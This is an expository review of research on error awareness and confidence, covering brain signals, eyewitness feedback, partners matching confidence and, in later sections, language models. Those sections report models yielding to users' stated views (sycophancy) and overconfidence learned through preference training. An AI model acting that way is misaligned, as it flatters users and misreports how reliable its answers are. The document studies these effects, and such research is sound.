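When neither a person's answer nor her rating reveals a mistake, researchers can still look for signs of it in her brain activity and later behavior. Electrodes on the scalp pick up two electrical responses to mistakes. The error-related negativity is a brief dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head that begins around the time of the wrong response and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. The error positivity is a slower rise, usually further back on the head, between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the response. Researchers usually measure both by comparing the average signal across many errors with the average for correct responses.

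Error awareness is a person's knowledge that she has made a mistake. Psychologists measure it by asking her, so an "unnoticed" error is one she didn't report. *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) points out that every study of error awareness has sorted errors by these self-reports.

### Errors people correct without noticing

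People nearly always know when they have pressed a wrong key, so Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, studied eye movements instead. A circle flashed to one side of the screen, and 15 students had to look to the opposite side. Their eyes often jumped towards the flash first. A second after the flash, they pressed a key if they thought their eyes had done this.

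| | Noticed errors | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Average size of the wrong movement | 8.7° | 7.8° |
| Average time before correcting it | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| Average reaction time on the next trial, if correct | 349 ms | 321 ms |

The early brain signal appeared after both noticed and unnoticed errors, with no significant difference in size. The later signal was much larger after noticed errors. People became more cautious only after errors they noticed.

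The students corrected about 97% of their errors, including most of those they didn't report. In a similar experiment, *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* (2012) found that people corrected 93.1% of their unnoticed errors but only 63.5% of their noticed ones. Correcting an error therefore doesn't show that the person noticed it. Yeung and Summerfield add that people can correct a response within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and sometimes do so even when told not to.

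With 15 participants, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues could have missed a modest difference in the early signal between noticed and unnoticed errors. The noticed errors were larger and lasted longer, which may have contributed to the difference in the later signal. People may also have suspected some of the "unnoticed" errors. They pressed the key after about 40% of their errors but only 2% of their correct movements, so they may have needed strong evidence before pressing it. A small later signal remained after unnoticed errors, and Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggest that people were partly aware of some of them.

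### The dispute over the early signal

*Error awareness and the error-related negativity* (Wessel, 2012) reviews a decade of conflicting results on whether the early signal varies with awareness of the error. The first study found that it did, the second did not, and later studies supported both results. Wessel attributes much of the disagreement to differences in design and analysis, especially in how researchers measured awareness.

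One difference is whether people know what the right response was. In 2000, Marten Scheffers and Michael Coles showed people faint letters and asked them to rate their accuracy from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct". The early signal followed the rating even when the rating was wrong, so it was large after correct responses that people thought were wrong and small after errors they thought were correct. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues explain that someone who misreads a letter has the wrong idea of which response is right, so a process that compares her response with that idea will make the same mistake as her rating. In the eye-movement task, people always knew where they should look, so the comparison could detect an error they didn't report.

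The form of the question also matters, because people who are unsure have to choose a side if the only answers are "error" and "no error". Suppose the early signal has a size of 6 when people are sure they made an error, 4 when they are unsure, and 2 when they are sure they were right. If half the reported errors and 80% of the unreported ones are unsure cases, the average signal will be 5 for reported errors and 3.6 for unreported ones. A small study could easily miss that difference, even though the signal is three times as large when people are sure they made an error as when they are sure they were right.

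*Is any awareness necessary for an Ne?* (Shalgi and Deouell, 2012) took confidence into account and found that the early signal did vary with awareness. Shalgi and Deouell discuss this result further in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (2013). *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (2020) also found that the effect of awareness on both signals depended on how confident people were when they judged their accuracy. So it is uncertain whether the early signal occurs when people are completely unaware of an error. The earlier results may show only that it occurs when people don't report one.

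Asking people about their errors may also change the signals. *The influence of error detection and error significance* (Porth, Mattes and Stahl, 2022) cites an experiment by Grützmann and colleagues in which both signals were larger when people had to rate their accuracy. The rating task may have made errors seem more important or drawn more attention to them.

### The later signal and graded doubt

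In 2010 Marco Steinhauser and Nick Yeung proposed that the later signal reflects accumulated evidence of an error. People judged brightness under time pressure, then said whether they had been right or wrong. Payments encouraged them to report errors freely in some blocks and cautiously in others. According to Yeung and Summerfield, the reports fitted a model in which people have a continuous sense of whether they were right and say "error" when it passes a criterion, which moved with the payments. The later signal was closely related to people's error reports, between conditions and from trial to trial, but the early signal was not.

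This resembles the post-choice accumulation of evidence described earlier, except that the evidence now concerns whether the response was a mistake. Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, treat becoming aware of an error as a decision, which people make when the evidence reaches a criterion. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, go further, arguing that the later signal is the accumulation process itself.

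If the later signal reflects accumulated evidence, it should also vary when people feel only slightly unsure. Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung tested this in 2015 by having people judge numbers of dots and rate their confidence on a six-point scale. The later signal shrank steadily as confidence rose, whether or not the answer was right. Brain activity that distinguished errors from correct responses also predicted how confident people were in their correct responses, including small differences near the top of the scale. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* (2025) found that an error signal shared by a visual and an auditory task also predicted people's confidence.

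The auditory task produced a later signal but no prominent early one. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) produced this combination deliberately in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. People saw a row of letters and pressed one of three keys to identify the middle letter. The outer letters always went with a different key, and the experimenters told people that pressing that key was always an error. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Someone who pressed the key for the outer letters on these trials could work out that she was wrong without knowing which key was right.

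The main analysis covered the 21 of 33 people who recognised these errors more than 40% of the time. They reported 81.6% of the errors, about as many as when the middle letter was visible. Compared with correct responses to briefly visible letters, these errors produced a later signal of 2.43 microvolts and an early signal of 0.08 microvolts, which was not significant. When people pressed the remaining keys, they could only guess, and they said they were unsure on 93% of these trials. The later signal was 1.54 microvolts on the analysed guesses, which fits the idea that it reflects doubt as well as certainty of an error.

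The evidence for a missing early signal is less secure. When Dumsky and colleagues used correct responses to letters shown for longer as the comparison, they found a significant difference of 0.55 microvolts in the early period. They attribute this to a difference between the two sets of correct responses. The test of whether the letter's visibility affected the two signals differently also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

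The later signal can appear even when people don't think their last response was wrong. Löschner and Steinhauser (2025), in *Right but Still Lousy*, had 24 people play a version of rock, paper, scissors with two choices per round. After a mistake on the first choice, they could at best draw. When they then chose correctly and got the draw, the later signal still appeared. A pattern classifier trained on this signal could also recognise the one that follows ordinary errors. A researcher who saw only the brain recording might therefore conclude that a person doubted her last choice when she was just disappointed with the round.

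### When the screen corrects the typist

In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump tested whether skilled typists detect errors from what their fingers do or from what they see. The typists typed words, and the computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. The researchers compared the typists' reports with whether their typing slowed down, as it usually does after a mistake.

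| What they typed | What the screen showed | What they tended to report | Did their typing slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | Correct | No |
| Error | Error | Error | Yes |
| Error | Correct word | Correct | Yes |
| Correct word | Error | Error | No |

In the last two rows, the typists' reports match what appeared on the screen, while their typing speed depends on the keys they actually pressed. This is a double dissociation, so a single cue cannot explain both measures. Surprise at a rare event contributes to slowing in some tasks, but it doesn't explain this result, because an inserted error should also have been surprising and it didn't slow the typists.

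Science News' *The fingers don't lie* quotes Logan as saying that "the fingers knew the truth". He suggests that a lower system does the typing while a higher one assigns credit and blame. This could be read to mean that the typists believed they had made an error and were mistaken about their own beliefs when they reported otherwise.

But the typists had good reason to trust the screen. Suppose a typist makes errors in 10% of words, and a feeling in her fingers is 50 times as likely after an error as after a correct word. When she has this feeling, she should be about 85% sure she made an error. Then she sees the correct word on the screen. If she thinks the screen shows the wrong result only once in a thousand words, she should now think the chance she made an error is about 0.6%. Her report that she typed the word correctly would then be her real belief, based on all her evidence, even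 though the computer had misled her.

This could explain why typists slowed down after errors that the computer corrected, if their fingers slowed before they had taken in what was on the screen. It less easily explains why they didn't slow down after errors that the computer inserted. If a single changing belief controlled both typing speed and reports, typists should have slowed as soon as they believed an inserted error was theirs. The results therefore favour a separate process that monitors keystrokes, unless the typists saw the inserted errors too late for the errors to affect their typing.

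### What an implicit signal can tell us

The early brain signal that distinguishes errors from correct responses may reflect conflict rather than a belief that an error occurred. Conflict arises when the right response becomes active just after the wrong one has begun. Yeung and Summerfield report that the signal starts at the same time as muscle activity that corrects the error, and that its size varies with how fast and how likely the correction is. Conflict requires some idea of the right response, so if the signal reflects conflict, it should disappear when people know they are wrong but not what would have been right. Dumsky and colleagues' main analysis supports this prediction. Their participants believed they had made an error but showed no detectable early signal, so the signal is a poor measure of that belief.

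Slower typing may instead be an automatic adjustment that helps prevent another mistake. People also adjust after doubtful decisions in other tasks. In *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* (2019), people required more evidence before their next decision when the later brain signal was larger. But the relation between slowing and awareness differs between tasks. Typists slowed after errors they denied, while people in the eye-movement experiment slowed only after errors they reported. The timing may matter, since a typist's next keystroke comes almost immediately, whereas the next eye movement came more than two seconds later.

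Researchers could test whether typists can use the information for anything besides slowing down by letting them choose which words to retype, with a reward based on the keys they had actually pressed. If typists more often chose to retype words the computer had corrected than words they had typed correctly, they would be using the information for a new purpose, as we would expect of a belief. The later brain signal already has some of this flexibility. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (2019) linked a similar signal both to confidence and to people's choices to see the evidence again before answering.

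A signal can also be too weak to justify a report. Suppose it is half a standard deviation higher on average after errors than after correct responses. The difference will be obvious over hundreds of trials, but on single trials the signal separates errors from correct responses with an AUROC of only 0.64. If 10% of responses are errors, even an unusually high signal, one standard deviation above the average for errors, raises the chance of an error to only 17%. A person with no other evidence should still say she was right, and in doing so she isn't hiding or failing to notice a belief that she was wrong. The same problem arises when a probe finds a weak error signal in a language model's internal activity.

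Researchers can test this explanation by making reports easier, as they did with blindsight. They could ask people which of two responses was the error, or pay them more for correctly reporting an error than they lose for a false alarm. If people could then identify errors they had previously denied, their original reports were probably too cautious. If they still performed at chance while researchers could reliably identify the same errors from the brain signal on single trials, weakness would not explain the gap. The signal would contain information that people couldn't use to answer the question.

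## How do other people change the confidence a person states?

The confidence people report can also depend on who is listening. A doctor who thinks a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right might say "probably" to a colleague and "I'm sure" to an anxious patient. Her private confidence is the same in both conversations, but she uses a different mapping, the rule that turns private confidence into a public statement. If the colleague disagrees and she then says "possibly", she may have begun to doubt the diagnosis, or she may just want to avoid an argument. A researcher who hears only her words can't tell which.

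People differ in how they put their confidence into words, even without any pressure. Bang (2015), in *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, asked 154 people how likely they were to be right when they used phrases such as "pretty sure" or "absolutely sure". On average, the phrases fell in a sensible order, but people meant very different probabilities by the same phrase.

### When two heads are better than one

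Sharing confidence can help a group decide whose answer to use. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, had pairs of people watch two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person first decided alone which display contained the patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

The researchers measured how sensitive each person was to contrast and compared the pair's joint sensitivity with the predictions of four models. The table gives each model's formula, where s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, and its prediction for a pair with equal sensitivities and a pair with very unequal ones.

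| What the partners use | Pair's sensitivity | If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1 | If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their answers, with a coin toss if they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| The answers of whoever has the better record | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Their evidence and how noisy it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

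In the first experiment, the partners in each of the 15 pairs were fairly similar in sensitivity, and the pairs were more sensitive together than their better member was alone, which ruled out the first two models. To separate the other two, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display. These unequal pairs gained no reliable benefit, and when one partner was less than about 40% as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Only the confidence model predicted this, since under its formula a pair beats its better member only if the weaker one is at least 41% as sensitive.

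Honest confidence can do harm when one partner is more sensitive than the other. Suppose the partners in the last column are each 80% sure of opposite answers. If the stimuli vary widely in strength, the more sensitive partner will be right about 71% of the time, because her evidence is less noisy. But a pair that goes by confidence alone will treat the disagreement as a tie.

In two further experiments, partners who could see only each other's choices did no better together than the better partner did alone, even with feedback after every trial. Partners who could talk did better together, even without feedback. But Bahrami and colleagues inferred from how well pairs decided that partners had shared their confidence, and the results don't show whether talking changed anyone's private confidence. Partners might also have shared their evidence and combined it badly, though the researchers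 never heard a pair describe evidence and reliability separately.

Pairs may not need to talk if they can compare confidence ratings. *Does interaction matter?* found that always taking the more confident partner's answer worked as well as discussion when partners were similarly reliable, but worse than discussion when they were not.

### Matching a partner's confidence

If partners always choose the more confident answer, a habitually confident person will overrule a modest one who is more often right. Partners seem to deal with this by drifting towards the same level of confidence, which psychologists call confidence matching.

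In the first of Bang's experiments on this, 60 students did a similar contrast task, once alone and once in pairs, rating their confidence from 1 to 6. In pairs, they couldn't speak to each other, and the computer took the more confident answer as the joint one. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between partners' average confidence was 0.28 when they worked alone and 0.69 when they worked together. Average confidence was 3.00 alone and 2.94 together, so they weren't just trying to outbid each other. The gap between partners' accuracy was slightly larger when they worked together, so they hadn't become more alike in accuracy either.

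Matching works well for equally accurate partners but can mislead unequal ones. Suppose one partner's private confidence is 95% on half the trials and 75% on the rest, while the other's is 65% on half and 55% on the rest. If both say "sure" half the time, then when they disagree, the pair will choose the second partner's "sure" answer, at 65%, over the first partner's "unsure" answer, at 75%. Across the 60 pairs in Bang's three experiments, the more accurate partner was only slightly more confident on average, and the difference in confidence didn't grow with the difference in accuracy. Pairs with similar accuracy came closer to their best possible joint performance. In Bang's simulations, matching could still help an unequal pair if the less accurate partner would otherwise be more confident.

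*Metacognitive Confidence and Communication in Dyadic Decision-Making* found that partners' confidence ratings converged whether or not they discussed their answers, but that convergence predicted better accuracy only when they didn't. Matching a partner's confidence may therefore matter less when the two can talk.

### Did they feel surer or only say so?

A partner's confidence may change how confident people privately are, or only what they report. A private change could be reasonable, because if an equally skilled partner is sure of most answers, the task may be easier than it feels. To distinguish these explanations, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2024), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, needed a measure of private confidence that the partner wouldn't see, so on a third of trials they let people look at an easier version of the stimulus before giving a final answer. Looking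 took only extra time, so someone who declined was presumably fairly sure already.

People worked with two simulated partners who were equally accurate but whose confidence averaged about 67% and 92%. In one version of the task, people received feedback and the answer given with more confidence became the pair's answer, so they had a reason to adjust their ratings but little to learn from their partner's confidence. In the other version, people received no feedback and gave no joint answer, and the payments rewarded accurate confidence.

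People matched their partners' confidence whether or not their answers were joint. In two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, stated confidence was 7.4 and 7.5 points higher with the confident partner when answers were joint, and 4.5 and 5.7 points higher when they weren't. These shifts are large, since confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only about 5 points.

When answers were joint, people didn't ask for less information with the confident partner, and if anything asked for slightly more. At the same stated confidence, they declined information more often with the modest partner, as if they were surer than they admitted. This held in both experiments and is good evidence that they had changed only the confidence they stated.

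The evidence that private confidence changed in the other version is weaker. People tended to seek less information with the confident partner, but the difference wasn't significant in either experiment (p = 0.09 and 0.10). The difference between the two versions was significant only in the first experiment. The versions also differed in feedback, payment and the joint rule, so the experiments can't show which of these mattered.

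Bang and colleagues looked in the brain for the mapping from private to stated confidence, using the experiment described earlier in which 28 people learned to match four simulated partners. People learned which partner they had only after judging the dots, so the partner couldn't have affected what they saw on that trial. To estimate private confidence, the researchers fitted a model that predicted each person's earlier ratings from motion strength, response time and partner. They then removed the partner's influence to predict what the person would have reported without it.

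Activity in the lateral frontal pole, at the front of the brain, was higher with the least and most confident partners, who required the largest adjustments. In the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes, activity first followed the researchers' estimate of private confidence and then, a few seconds later, the rating people gave. The two regions were also more closely coupled when the estimate and the rating differed more. This fits the idea that people form a private level of confidence and then adjust it for their audience. But to estimate private confidence, the researchers assumed that partners affected only the adjustment. If a partner had also changed how sure people felt, the model would have removed that change from the estimate too.

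### Competing for a client

People who want influence may exaggerate their confidence. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for a client who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. On each trial, the client chose which adviser to follow. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

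About 120 people gave advice to a client while competing with a simulated rival to be chosen. On average, they expressed more confidence than the grid justified, especially when the client was ignoring them. They exaggerated most when the client ignored them even though their recent advice had been better than the rival's. The same pattern appeared when real people filled all three roles. Money alone doesn't explain it, because only the online participants earned more when the client chose them. About a third of people instead seemed to become more confident when the client chose them.

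Advisers may have exaggerated in general without any strategy, because they overestimated the proportions in the grid or used the five levels differently from the researchers. Those errors don't easily explain why their confidence depended on the client's choice, which carried no information about the coin. That pattern suggests advisers changed what they said, but Hertz and colleagues compared the advice with the grid, not with the advisers' private beliefs. An ignored adviser might really have found the next grid more convincing. A private bet on the urn would have helped show whether advisers' beliefs changed or only their stated confidence.

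In another setting, the wish to persuade did change private beliefs. In a 2019 experiment by the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, people took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before the participants met anyone, the researchers asked them privately how well they thought they had done and paid them for accuracy. Those who knew they would be trying to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest. They had nothing to gain by exaggerating in private, so they had apparently begun to persuade themselves. A person who adjusts her statements for an audience may therefore end up believing them, and a private measure of her confidence will then agree with the public one even though neither is well founded.

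### Witnesses who learn they chose the suspect

Confident but mistaken eyewitnesses have helped convict innocent people in more than 220 criminal cases in the United States. In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed that a simple remark can raise the confidence such witnesses report. Their participants tried to identify a culprit from a lineup that didn't include him, so everyone who picked someone was wrong. Some were then told something like "Good, you identified the suspect". They later said they had been more certain when they made the choice, and recalled a better view of the culprit, than people who heard nothing.

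A witness who picks someone from a lineup can reasonably become more confident on learning that the police already suspected that person, because they may have other evidence. But what she learned can't change how certain she was at the lineup. If she was 60% sure then and now says she was 90% sure, she is wrong about her earlier confidence, even if 90% is a fair estimate today.

The US National Science Foundation, which funded a series of these experiments, reports that the effect persists even when the feedback comes 48 hours later. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* describes a study of 134 witnesses to real crimes, who answered questions before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect. Before the feedback, those who had picked the suspect answered differently from those who had picked someone else, so the first statement contained useful information.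 Feedback can destroy that information for a jury. People who watched videotaped testimony believed accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones, but when the witnesses had received confirming feedback, viewers believed both about equally often.

Most of this evidence consists of what witnesses say, and they might remember their original doubt but hide it to seem consistent. Researchers could test this by recording a witness's confidence before the feedback and later paying her to recall it accurately. If she still overstated it, her memory would have changed, not just her public account.

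### Raters who prefer confident answers

Preference training puts language models under a pressure that resembles competition for a client. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hesitant one that is right, the language model will learn to sound confident. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer the confident answer, but it doesn't measure the effect.

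*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared two models before and after preference training. The models stated a wide range of confidence levels before the training and mostly high ones after it. The paper also found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Training on these scores would raise a model's stated confidence even if its answers stayed the same.

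That comparison can't show whether the models' answer probabilities rose as well. In a person, we might describe the change as a change in how they report their private confidence. But preference training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, so it could change the answer probabilities too. To find out, researchers would have to measure stated confidence and answer probabilities on the same questions, both before and after training.

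### Users who push back

Users also influence models during a conversation. Researchers use the term sycophancy for answers that please users by adopting their views. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions after the user had mentioned one of the options. That option generally became more probable, and the others less so. On one question, a model gave the correct answer a probability of 63.7% when the user mentioned no option, but mentioning a wrong answer shifted probability toward it. Options that were already almost certain or almost impossible changed little. Pressure from a user can therefore affect the type-1 answer itself as well as how confidently the model describes it.

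Such a shift isn't always a fault, because a user's opinion may be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate evidence from deference by asking a model for a probability without any opinion, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. Suppose the model gives 60%, 70% and 85%. The rise to 70% may reflect the information in the opinion, but the further rise to 85% depends on whose opinion it is. *BASIL* measures these changes in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. In this example, the third party's opinion adds 0.44 and attributing it to the user adds another 0.89.

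This is much the same distinction Friedemann and colleagues drew between learning from a partner and adapting to one. *BASIL* acknowledges that the control is imperfect, because a model may guess that a user who mentions only one outside opinion agrees with it. All three figures are stated probabilities, so they don't show whether another measure of confidence changed too.

A challenge with no content adds no new evidence, so evidence can't explain a change of answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) had models answer four-option questions, then challenged them with a question such as "Are you sure?" and let them reply. The researchers took the final answer from the scores the model gave the four options. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, the challenge improves accuracy when the original accuracy is below c/(c + k). With c at 30% and k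 at 10%, the break-even point is 75%. A model that starts at 60% will rise to 66%, and one that starts at 90% will fall to 84%.

The length of the reply made a large difference. With replies limited to 96 tokens, accuracy in three tests with Qwen models stayed about the same or fell, by up to 2.6 points. With 1,024 tokens, it rose by 3.8 to 5.7 points. The longer replies mostly helped models correct errors, and had much less effect on how often they abandoned right answers. So a model that changes its answer under pressure may be using the extra text to check its work rather than simply giving in. People can also check their work after choosing an answer.

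*Room to Reconsider* also trained a probe on the models' internal activity, using only cases in which they had corrected themselves. With short replies, the probe helped predict when the models would abandon a right answer, even after controlling for their original confidence. With full replies, it did not improve the prediction. When replies are short, correcting an error and abandoning a right answer may therefore partly depend on the same internal state. This would make it hard to train a model to resist users without also making it less likely to correct its errors. Steering the models' internal activity did not reduce sycophancy selectively.

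These studies show that users can change a model's answer probabilities, final answers and stated confidence, but none of the studies compares stated confidence with a second signal under the same pressure. The experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier comes closer. When an answer seemed to come from the user instead of the model, the model's stated percentage and its probability of calling the answer true fell by similar amounts. But both are judgments about an answer already given, so they could share a bias that the original answer probability doesn't have.

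A version of Friedemann and colleagues' experiment would be a better test. After a user pushes back, researchers could ask the model for its confidence, measure its answer probability, and let it look something up before it commits to an answer. If it stated less confidence but was as likely as before to give the same answer and to look something up, the user would have changed only the confidence it stated. Researchers can't undo the effect of telling a witness "Good, you identified the suspect", but they could delete the user's remark and ask the model again. Its answer probability would return to the original value, because a conversation doesn't alter its weights.

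## What do a language model's conflicting signals each predict?

A model's stated confidence and its answer probability often disagree, even when no user disputes the answer. To find out what each signal predicts, researchers can record both for the same answers, then check which answers were right and which ones the model stuck with.

Kumaran did this in the study of eight models mentioned earlier. Four answered directly and four wrote out their reasoning first. Each model answered a question. In a separate request, it received the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right, usually by choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A third request included the question and the answer but not the rating, and the model had to either give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. The first two requests didn't mention abstaining, so the model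 couldn't adjust its rating to suit the later decision.

### Standing by an answer and being right

Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each signal. The AUROC for correctness shows how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC for abstention shows how well it separates answers the model committed to from answers it withheld. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

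A signal with an AUROC of 0.76 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness has a gap of +0.16, which is the average given earlier for stated confidence. That average covers 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating scale. For answer probability, the average gap over 23 combinations was not significantly different from zero. The wording of the abstention prompt had little effect on this difference between the two signals. When Kumaran removed a warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry", GPT-4o abstained on 35% of questions in one test instead of 72%, but the gap for stated confidence remained.

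The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures anything besides the chance of being right. Suppose a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence is above 70%. Every answer it commits to then has higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. If its confidence predicts correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is +0.40, even though the model decides using only its estimate of whether it is right.

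Kumaran therefore removed what stated confidence and answer probability had in common. Suppose a model usually gives 80% confidence when its answer probability is 0.6. If it gives 90% for one such answer, the extra 10 points are the residual, the part of stated confidence that answer probability doesn't explain. In the models that answered directly, this residual still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). In the reverse analysis, the part of answer probability that stated confidence didn't explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

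The residual predicted abstention but not correctness, which rules out the explanation that stated confidence predicts abstention well because it contains evidence about correctness that answer probability misses. Kumaran also argues that if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would predict neither outcome. That is true only if the noise affects the rating and not the later decision. If a model overestimated how likely familiar-looking answers were to be correct, it would rate them highly and also abstain less often on them, so the residual would predict abstention but not correctness. Stated confidence could then be an estimate of correctness with a consistent error.

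### Models that reason before answering

In the models that answered directly, answer probability was the better guide to correctness, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal labels. The models that reasoned first showed a similar decision-truth gap for stated confidence, but answer probability lost its clear advantage. Kumaran could compare the two signals in seven cases, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of them:

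| Model | Test | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA (facts) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro (science and mathematics) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA (graduate level) | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SuperGPQA | 0.56 | 0.64 |

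A model that reasons before answering has often already reached its answer in the reasoning, so the final probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. To get around this, Kumaran cut the reasoning off 95% of the way through on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro and read the probabilities there. That point was too early on SuperGPQA, where the AUROC was about 0.52, compared with 0.58 at the end of the reasoning. These comparisons therefore depend partly on where the researcher reads the probabilities, which might have performed better if read another way.

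### Four phases of abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether confidence makes a model abstain or only happens to be low when it does. The experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and had four phases:

1. The models answered with no option to abstain, and the researchers recorded their answer probabilities and stated confidence.
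2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did.
3. The researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The models received an explicit rule, such as to abstain if they were less than 70% confident. The threshold varied from 0% to 100%.

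In the first phase, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. In the second, it answered 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. That is about 34 fewer right answers and 23 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Its answer probability in the first phase was a much better predictor of whether it would later abstain than the question's difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%.

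Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen), even after controlling for answer probability and difficulty. Answer probability likewise improved predictions based on stated confidence. The two signals had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence predicted correctness less well than answer probability did. So a model's decision to abstain is related to something in its stated confidence that its answer probabilities don't capture, which agrees with Kumaran's residual analysis.

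In the third phase, the researchers used a technique called steering. They took 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which it was only slightly more probable. The difference in average internal activity between the two sets gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's activity on new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the additional answers were, on average, not much less accurate than the ones it already gave.

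The experiment shows convincingly that this direction controls abstention. It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in an answer, because the researchers chose the questions partly by how probable abstaining was. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence. They measured the shift by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstention option, and this comparison nearly determines whether the model abstains. Kumaran's later study avoids the problem by using activity recorded before anyone had mentioned abstaining. Kumaran took the direction that separated high from low stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with answer probability. Pushing the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction still made it abstain more often.

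The fourth phase showed that models follow explicit thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o's answer probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases tested, it abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. A rule such as "answer only if you are 80% sure" may therefore produce a very different cut-off from the one the user intended.

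### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If untrained ratings predict correctness poorly, developers could train models to give better ones. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with this probability. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with it on new questions, though the researchers read these predictions from a probe instead of asking for them in words.

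The trained models had learned to track two different things. One was accuracy, as intended. The other was consistency, meaning how far the model's probabilities are concentrated on a single option, whether or not that option is right. Yax and colleagues measured consistency on a scale from 0, when all the options are equally probable, to 1, when one option has all the probability:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

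Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and consistency here is one minus the normalized entropy. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three options 0.01. Its accuracy on this question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. If its confidence follows consistency, it will be very confident in a wrong answer.

When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical topics and tested it on others, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence went back to tracking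 consistency. Over all the questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence tracked consistency.

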